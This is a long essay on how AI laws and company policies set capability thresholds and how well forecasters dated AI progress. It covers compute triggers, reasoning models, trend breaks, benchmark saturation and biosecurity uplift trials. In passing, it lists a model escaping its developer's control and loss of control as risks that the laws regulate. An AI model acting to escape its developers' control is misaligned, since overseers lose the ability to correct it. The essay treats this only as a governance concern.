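Lawmakers have regulated models by the amount of computation used to train them, because a test for biological weapons expertise is hard to write into a statute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

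A developer can predict precisely when it will cross this threshold, because it plans the computation for a training run in advance. The Act uses this predictability by requiring the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that its model will meet it, which can be before training ends. But knowing the amount of computation in advance gives the developer little information about what the model will be able to do.

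California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. If the largest training runs grow 4.2-fold a year, the rate given by CeSIA, they will reach the Californian threshold about nineteen months after the European one.

A fixed threshold also relies on an assumption about how capable a model trained with a given amount of computation will be, and that capability rises as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is at the slow end of the estimates Byrnes examined. After two years, a developer could match a 10^25-operation model with an eighth of the computation and stay well below the threshold. The Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold for this reason. Neither law's threshold counts the computation a finished model uses to answer questions,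 and this omission matters more now that developers sell reasoning models.

For models above the computation threshold, SB 53 relies on foresight about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their capability thresholds, and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company.

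The law leaves each company to choose its own thresholds, so they miss any danger the company fails to foresee. It also doesn't require companies to estimate when a model will reach a threshold. It adds warning time mainly by giving people outside the company information earlier than they might otherwise have had it.

### A legal framework that asks for dates

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers models above the computation threshold. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

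For these risks, a signatory defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not reached. It describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must then estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it can draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other companies. The signatory must also explain its assumptions and uncertainty.

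This comes closer than any of the company policies to producing a usable warning. It puts a date next to a list of safeguards, so a regulator can check whether the safeguards will be ready in time. If a company expects to reach a tier in 12 to 30 months and the necessary security would take 36, the regulator can see the problem even though the forecast is vague.

The requirement has weaknesses. A company could give a range so wide that no outcome would prove it wrong. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, so independent forecasters may never be able to check the estimates against what happened. The Code also lets each company choose its forecasting method, which could be extending a trend in test scores, reasoning about a technique it expects to work, or asking a panel of experts.

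Other parts of the Code rely on trends in a more familiar way. Companies run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as after a certain amount of time or training computation. They must include a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for capabilities that testers may have missed. The Code sensibly gives no number for this margin, since Anthropic couldn't justify its own.

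| Instrument | Part | Kind of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests at every 4× step, 6× buffer | Trend in effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Informal forecasts of test results | Trend extrapolation, up to six months ahead |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Weapons thresholds | Foresight about harm, undated |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months | Assumed pace of progress |
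| Google, 2026 | Critical Capability Levels | Foresight about harm, undated |
| Google, 2026 | Alert thresholds and buffer | Trend up to the next assessment |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards for models forecast to be Critical | Any method, undated |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Developer's own training plans |
| EU Code of Practice | Estimates for reaching the next tier | Any method, dated |
| SB 53 | Companies' published thresholds | Foresight about harm, undated |

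## Whether the trend survived reasoning models

The EU chose a training-computation threshold when developers improved models mainly by spending more on training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first public reasoning model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's chart of o1's scores on a hard mathematics exam. The scores rose when OpenAI gave the model more reinforcement learning and when the model spent longer on each question. If technique foresight works, somebody should have described this method beforehand, and if trend extrapolation works, the earlier curves should have kept predicting the scores of models that used it.

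### What researchers had published before o1

Game-playing programs had long played better with more thinking time. Shannon's chess method depends on this, since a program that looks further ahead usually chooses better moves. In 2017 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero also used thinking time for training. A neural network suggested promising moves, a search explored where they led, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search selected. Repeating this cycle made the program far stronger than any human. Ord gives its final rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, when the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Other researchers, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, independently proposed the same cycle in 2017.

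In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far thinking time can replace training. He trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and varied how many positions each model searched before a move, from 1 to 512. On a 9×9 board, a model trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to play equally well. Jones was surprised that one could substitute for the other so easily, because he had thought of play as needing much less computation than training. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

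Language models don't have a board to search, but researchers found other ways to use extra computation. In 2021 a group at OpenAI trained a *verifier*, a second model that judged many attempts at a school maths problem and picked the most promising. A small model with a verifier did slightly better than one about thirty times its size. In 2022 Wei and colleagues introduced *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the user shows the model worked examples so that it writes out its own steps before answering. This made large models much better at problems with several steps. An even simpler method is to take the most common of many answers. According to Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, this raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of competition maths problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts.

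Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI brought several of these methods together in *Trading off Compute in Training and Inference*, published in July 2023. They estimated that on most language tasks, 10 to 100 times as much inference computation could replace about 10 times as much training computation. Where a computer could check answers with little computation, as with code that has to pass tests, 100,000 to a million times as much inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. So on some tasks, developers could already use GPT-4 to imitate a model larger than any in existence. Villalobos and Atkinson advised anyone writing policy on dangerous AI capabilities to take this into account.

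### Who predicted it, and when

Villalobos and Atkinson's paper was the clearest of these warnings, but it gave no date. It was also mostly about getting more out of finished models, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length. The two expected companies to keep inference cheap in public products and reserve the more capable versions for internal use or a few customers, but OpenAI offered o1 to ordinary subscribers.

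Noam Brown, who built the first program to beat top players at no-limit Texas hold 'em poker and later helped create o1, discussed the power of inference-time computation in a February 2023 interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023). According to TubeGraph's summary of a later podcast, he recalled thinking in late 2021 that finding a general way to scale inference for language models could take at least a decade. It took two or three years. After o1's release, Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had believed something in this direction was promising, but that the path was never clear.

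Others knew of the idea but did not see how soon it would work. In late 2023, after press reports about an OpenAI project called Q*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued in *Why I strong-downvoted* that applying reinforcement learning to language models was an obvious idea that people had struggled with for years. That December, Willison (2023) posted a remark by a speaker who thought that language models visibly lacked planning and concluded that they were not a path to superintelligence. The lack of planning was a real bottleneck, but nine months later o1 showed that developers could make progress on it without abandoning language models.

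None of these people published a date for reasoning models, so they predicted the direction but not the timing. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a Latent Space interview from June 2025, Brown said the method could only have worked after GPT-4. Anyone who had known this in 2021 could have extended the trend in model size to estimate when models would be good enough for the method to work. But Brown made the point nine months after o1 came out. The Stanford course's sequence of precedents, from poker and Go to o1, also benefits from hindsight, since nobody compiles a list of promising ideas that led nowhere.

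The 2023 warning gave no date, but it came early enough for lawmakers to respond with little effort. Villalobos and Atkinson published it fourteen months before o1 was released and before the EU adopted the AI Act. Lawmakers could have made their computation thresholds allow for inference, or relied more on tests of ability. Neither the EU nor California made its threshold allow for inference.

### A jump and a steeper line

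By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated that METR's time horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. At 135 days per doubling, going from 5 hours to 40 hours takes 405 days, compared with about 630 at the historical rate. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be ready 40 days early instead of about 265.

METR's January 2026 revision gave an even shorter doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Part of the change came from new tasks, which made the trend steeper by lowering METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. But the old tasks alone gave a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole series, so most of the acceleration had appeared before METR changed the tasks.

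These figures could reflect a one-time jump, a lasting change in slope, or both. ryan_greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a bump when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, followed by a return to a pace closer to the old one. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw a similar pattern in the 80% horizons, which seemed to rise quickly until o3 and then resume their earlier slope at a higher level.

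Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found evidence that reasoning models brought both a jump in capabilities and faster improvement afterwards. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted the next six months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. The two-line method also requires knowing which models use the new technique, which a forecaster working only from past scores would not have known.

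In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, the slope is 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When OpenAI released the first o1 models, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the old line, or around nine months of progress at the old pace. To separate the effects of the jump and the slope, suppose a threshold is 15 points above the old line in September 2024, which corresponds roughly to an eightfold longer time horizon.

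| Distance to threshold | Old pace | Jump, then old pace | Jump, then new pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 30 months | 21 months | 9 months |
| 45 points | 90 months | 81 months | 35 months |

The jump shortens the warning time by nine months however far away the threshold is, while the steeper slope shortens it more for distant thresholds. For the nearer threshold, a safeguard that takes twenty months to prepare would have been ready just in time after the jump alone, but the steeper slope would have made it eleven months late.

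Extending the old trend line from early 2025 gives a score of 162 in about the spring of 2029, but Claude Fable 5 reached it in June 2026, almost three years earlier. Improvement stayed steady after reasoning models arrived, but at a faster rate that few people had predicted.

Establishing the new slope also took a long time. METR's first report, in March 2025, mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months, but based it on only six data points. METR published its revised estimate sixteen months after o1, long enough for time horizons to grow about twelvefold at 135 days per doubling. Anyone who waited for firm evidence of the change would have lost much of the warning time they were trying to calculate. Someone who understood o1 could have distrusted the old slope sooner, in line with Grace's tentative finding that jumps often come with a change of pace. But they could also have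 overreacted. The very fast progress ryan_greenblatt had thought plausible would have brought eight-hour horizons by August 2025, much longer than GPT-5's.

### What else could have caused the change

Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration on Epoch AI's index, even though an earlier Epoch AI analysis dated it to April 2024, five months before o1. That date may come from fitting a single bend to a jump. If we extend the faster line backward, it meets the slower one around February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed, so a bend in early 2024 doesn't require anything important to have happened then. Epoch AI also warns that the data before 2023 are uncertain, and in that analysis it estimated the earlier pace at 8 points a year rather than 6.

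Within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more inference computation and trained them to write out their reasoning, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. The gains are clearest in programming and maths, where a computer can mark the answers and developers have concentrated their efforts. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. However, it had only about a year of earlier data, which may not be enough to detect a change.

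If the speed-up came from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, it should fade once that training uses a large share of a developer's computation; if it came from longer thinking, it should fade as answers become too expensive. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown for similar reasons. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown yet, though AI's own contribution to research may have begun to hide it.

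### Computation triggers after o1

Reasoning models also made training computation a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In the first version of his analysis, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offered a rule of thumb:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in training + 0.7 × extra powers of ten in inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and then gives it 10,000 times as much inference as usual. Those four extra powers of ten of inference count as 2.8 powers of ten of training, so the model might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 operations, well above the EU and Californian thresholds. Ord wrote in February 2025 that this threatened to "break" the whole approach of using training thresholds. By October he wrote instead that it "complicates" the approach, partly because many techniques stop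 helping after a certain amount of inference. The most capable models are also still likely to need a great deal of training.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested Ord's argument against benchmark results. On a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million *tokens* (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to score 70%. Models with ten times as much training needed 111,300, about a fourteenth as many. Ruiloba Portilla finds that, in general, making up for a tenfold cut in training takes about 25 times as much inference. At that rate, a thousandfold cut would take about 16,000 times as much, which is close to Ord's figure. They disagree over whether the gains continue that far. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens,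 and models with more training did better at any given amount of inference. But the point at which scores levelled off generally moved higher over time.

On this evidence, a model with a tenth of another's training can catch up fairly easily, but it remains doubtful that one with a thousandth can. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that on some tests, reasoning models did as well as ordinary models with ten times as much training computation, a larger gain than Anthropic's original 6× safety buffer allowed for. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some other improvements made after the main training had the same effect as 5 to 20 times as much training, for less than 1% of its cost. Anthropic's calendar rule was meant to catch gains like these.

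Lawmakers can't solve this just by adding inference to the total, because the amount of inference depends on what each user asks of the model. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to use long reasoning well, or thresholds based on tests that allow a large amount of inference. The EU could adopt test-based thresholds under its existing law, but California would have to amend SB 53. The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies to account for inference when they assess risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement in the literature that training computation is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but can't be the only criterion.

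Inference scaling can also give some warning. Villalobos and Atkinson proposed that safety researchers run models with unusually large amounts of inference to see what cheaper models will be able to do later. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running one group of benchmarks at a given level of performance fell by a median of 73-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that is a hundred times too expensive for most users becomes affordable in about thirteen months. That is enough time to build a safeguard against widespread misuse if building it takes a year, but the delay doesn't protect against a well-funded attacker who needs only a few answers and can pay for them immediately.

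### The Mythos Preview departure

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it withheld from general release. The model appeared to outpace even the faster trend. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had made about six months of progress in two months on its version of the capabilities index. But outsiders who converted the score to Epoch AI's scale got about 161, which was roughly on trend.

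Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's trend broke but the industry's did not. Epoch AI's trend line for the whole industry was at about 159.5 that week, with a 90% interval from 157 to 164, so Mythos's score of 161 was unremarkable. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 155 in February, about two points below the line. Anthropic then gained six points in two months, which would have taken about five months at the industry's pace. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 sixteen days after the Mythos announcement.

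Part of the dispute over the size of the break is about measurement. Anthropic calculated that its progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure relies on just two models, so a small error in either model's score would change it greatly. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index might contain more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. But a reader pointed out that the outside estimates had started from Anthropic's scores, so a different mix of tasks can't explain why those estimates looked less impressive.

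Time horizons didn't settle the matter. Todd expected a 50% horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview, based on the correlation between the two measures. Globaia puts the longest horizon METR had measured by April 2026 at roughly 17 hours. An increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 17 in two months implies a doubling time of about four months, which would be on trend. But 17 hours is above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable results, so the true horizon could have been much longer.

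Scale is another possible cause. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times as large. An unusually big training run would bring future progress forward, but Anthropic couldn't keep increasing its spending at that rate. Anthropic credited human research, though it kept the details of the advance secret. Todd also considered that models might be acquiring general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace should continue. He thought chance and a large training run were the most plausible explanations.

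Later results on Epoch AI's index favour a one-time gain. Claude Fable 5 set a new record in June, half a point above the existing line, and no public model had beaten it by the end of August, though models that companies kept private may have improved faster. But a one-time gain can still make a warning useless. In February, a planner at Anthropic who extended the company's own trend could have placed a threshold six months away and started work on a safeguard that takes four months. Mythos Preview would have reached the threshold in two months, before the safeguard was ready.

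## How accurately scores and dangerous capabilities have been dated

Many people have published dated forecasts of AI progress, and by late 2026 enough of the dates had passed to check the forecasts. Most forecasters who predicted test scores expected AI to reach them later than it did, in several cases by years.

Many of these forecasts come from one panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Since June 2025, 339 experts from AI research, economics, industry and policy have answered its regular surveys. *Superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions, as do members of the public.

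### Forecasts of test scores

One of the panel's first questions was about FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished maths problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. When the panel answered in mid-2025, the best score its members had seen was 19%. The median expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The actual score was about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

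*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews the forecasts Todd made as a member of this panel. He says he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By his account, the first figure was 62 points too low, and AI nearly reached the second more than three years early. But the question that Murphy and colleagues reproduce did not include a 2026 date. If the 32% was Todd's forecast for the end of 2025, it was only 9 points too low.

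The test also changed in 2026, when Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected errors in the problems. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores then rose for all models but their rankings stayed similar, so part of the gap between the old forecasts and the 94% comes from the correction.

The panel made a similar mistake about programming. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, the median expert in late 2025 expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five of the fifteen problems, so each one moved the score by almost seven points. Even so, the leading models before it had together solved only three.

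Forecasters did worst on famous unsolved problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000), was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the month before, although formal validation could take several years. The panel came closer. In 2025 its median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2030. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

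Forecasts for the year ahead have been off by months. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% interval from 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she predicted more because recent progress might have been faster. She withdrew the forecast seven weeks later, when Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, one doubling short of her prediction with ten months left in the year.

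At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon would have passed 24 hours in late May. METR's November update allows a later date, but no later than late August, because it put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours (a working week), and going from 24 hours to 40 takes a little under three months at the same rate. The date Cotra forecast was about four to seven months too late. A planner who relied on it would have expected almost a year of warning but would have had between four and a half and seven and a half months. A safeguard that took six months to prepare might have been ready in time, but one that took nine months would not. Cotra's new guess, more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, may be too high.

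In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year: 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

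| Milestone | Who forecast it | Expected | Reached | How late the forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous open maths problem | Median AI researcher, 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 (apparently) | About 27 years |
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | Median expert, late 2025 | End of 2030 | Around the end of 2025 | About 5 years |
| 75% on FrontierMath | Median expert, mid-2025 | End of 2030 | By September 2026 | At least 51 months |
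| 80% time horizon of 3 hours | Median member of the public, spring 2026 | End of 2026 | By May 2026 | About 8 months |
| 50% time horizon of 24 hours | Cotra, January 2026 | End of 2026 | Late May to late August 2026 (estimated) | 4 to 7 months |

### Why the dates were late, and who did better

Extending a trend did not produce the largest errors. If the 80% time horizon starts at 1.5 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 210 days, its historical rate, it reaches 3.5 hours at the end of the year, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. But the median expert expected it to reach eight hours only in 2030, while the same slow doubling time would get it there in September 2027. The experts' longer-term forecast therefore assumed that progress would slow down.

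Todd predicted 6 hours for the end of 2026, which is close to what the doubling time since 2023 gives. But in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between it and the slower one. He also blames a misreading of how scores rise. On the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index, each equal gain in capability multiplies the odds of solving a problem by the same amount. If each gain doubles the odds, a model that starts at 2% goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone who saw the first two gains and expected three more percentage points from each of the next four would have predicted 20% instead of 57%.

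Results from an older tournament also support simple extrapolation. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts in the field. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. This supports extrapolating AI scores only modestly, since many of the questions were about things that change slowly. The same forecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they didn't underestimate AI just because they expected little change in general.

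People who followed AI closely made better forecasts over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions by 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, less than a percentage point from the result. For RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks, they predicted 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13. Half of them expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but this group was no more accurate than the rest. The forecasters' advantage therefore probably came from knowing the field and its recent trends rather than from optimism about AI.

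Forecasters sometimes overestimated progress. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 15 forecasts for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was about 66%, but the actual best score was 41%. The 421 forecasters also expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, where the best model reached 81%.

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. Of five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two findings are compatible because pass-or-fail grading counts a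 prediction that comes true a few months late as a failure. The site also picks the most prominent predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 as a story of very fast progress, has been among the more accurate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the story, so something it placed a year ahead would arrive one to five months late. (Its authors at the AI Futures Project still had to bring their own forecasts forward during 2026.)

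For a planner, a forecast that is too late is more dangerous than one that is too early. Someone who expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath in 2030 and planned a three-year programme around that date would have waited until the end of 2027 to begin, more than a year after AI had passed that score. A forecast that was too early, like the one on Metaculus, would have made the programme start sooner than necessary, which wastes money but leaves the protection in place.

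### Forecasts of techniques

Forecasts of techniques are harder to score, since few have dates and people tend to remember the ones that came true. *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, is unusually easy to check because it makes forecasts for each year from 2022 to 2026. For 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that developers would care less about making models bigger and more about having them run for longer before they answer. He described this general approach three years before OpenAI released o1 and dated it to within about a year. He also expected developers to link many copies of a model into "bureaucracies", similar to today's teams of agents, and he expected useful AI assistants in 2026.

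Other parts of the essay were wrong. Kokotajlo thought AI would match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI-powered propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which hasn't happened. He predicted developers' actions more accurately than their effects on society.

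Someone who trusted the essay in 2021 would have had three years to prepare for models that reason at length, long enough to build safeguards like the ones that took Anthropic twenty months. But nobody could have known in 2021 that this essay would prove more accurate than its rivals. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, also had good reasons to believe in the technique when he predicted it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. AI Forecast Ledger counts that prediction as a miss. Deep learning did become good at reading medical scans, but hospitals still need radiologists.

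### From a high score to a dangerous ability

The difference between a model's capabilities and their consequences is especially important for biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. Most expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was more than five years late.

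The median expert also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team's score. By those estimates, the risk had risen fivefold years before most of the experts expected it to.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial from that summer with a different result. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Half the participants could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%),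 compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This time forecasters had expected too much of AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. Superforecasters, who had done worst on AI scores in the 2022 tournament, came closest, with 16% and 8%. Virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%. The groups were small, so the exact differences between them are uncertain, but expertise in viruses evidently didn't make it easier to judge what a novice could do with a chatbot.

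One reason for the gap is that the virology test gives the model well-chosen questions, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and then carry out the answer by hand. In the trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Too few people completed the core tasks for the trial to rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five laboratory tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

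In 2025 OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis had given this a 30% chance. A model could qualify for the higher rating by giving people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating such a threat, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet this standard. The forecast can be checked because it was about a company's rating. But neither that rating nor a trial of older models can establish whether a novice could actually have made a weapon with GPT-5.2.

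Anthropic calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biological tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests alone can't show that the risk is high. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models arrive before such trials end. Hong and colleagues began their trial on 26 June 2025 and published it on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months later. At the growth rate since 2023, the time horizon for software tasks would have grown 3.5-fold in that period. Biological skills needn't improve at the same rate, but developers had still replaced the tested models by the time the trial was published.

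A longer or larger trial would reduce the uncertainty about a particular model but add to the detection lag. It also wouldn't settle which result counts as dangerous. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 given different trial results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded with AI, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These estimates rise steadily, with no obvious place for a threshold. A company has to decide how much risk is too much before anyone can forecast when its models will reach that level.

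### When models outgrow the test

Even an agreed threshold is hard to date if the tests can't measure how close the best models are to it. A test *saturates* when models do so well on it that it can no longer separate them. Cotra reports that METR's tests included 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

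The interval was so wide partly because METR had few tasks as long as eight hours, and shorter tasks do less to separate models with long horizons. On the time-horizon curve with the slope of 0.86 used earlier, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 89% of one-hour tasks, and a model with a 66-hour horizon succeeds on 97%. On twenty such tasks, the first would fail about twice and the second about once or not at all, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On eight-hour tasks, the gap is much larger, with success rates of 59% and 86%.

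The interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about thirteen months of progress, so forecasters who agreed on everything else could still differ by more than a year on the date.

Models were also nearing the maximum score on cybersecurity tests. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis expected 62% by the end of 2025, and the best model scored 82%. Based on the forecasters' written reasons, Epoch AI suspects that some of them assumed the tasks would stay hard instead of extending the existing trend. But even a perfect forecast of that score would soon have stopped being informative, because a model at 82% can gain only 18 more points, however much better it becomes at hacking. Eight months later, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical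 level.

New, longer tasks can restore some precision, but Cotra doubts that task length will remain a meaningful measure. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but a year-long project usually consists of smaller pieces that a team can share. If AI agents could divide work that well, a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size. A forecaster waiting for a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would then expect four or five more doublings, or about seventeen months at the recent pace, before a danger that could already be present. Cotra thinks dividing work this way probably won't fully succeed, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

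### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Saturation is a problem at the top of a test, while at the bottom an ability can seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called abilities *emergent* if smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes their conclusion that such abilities "cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating" from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of multi-step reasoning, where scores stayed at the level of random guessing until models reached a certain size and then rose well above it. If dangerous abilities emerge in this way, a trend in the relevant score gives no warning.

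Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers mark the answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. When researchers compare the same models on a finer measure, such as the probability they give to each correct piece of the answer, the scores improve smoothly.

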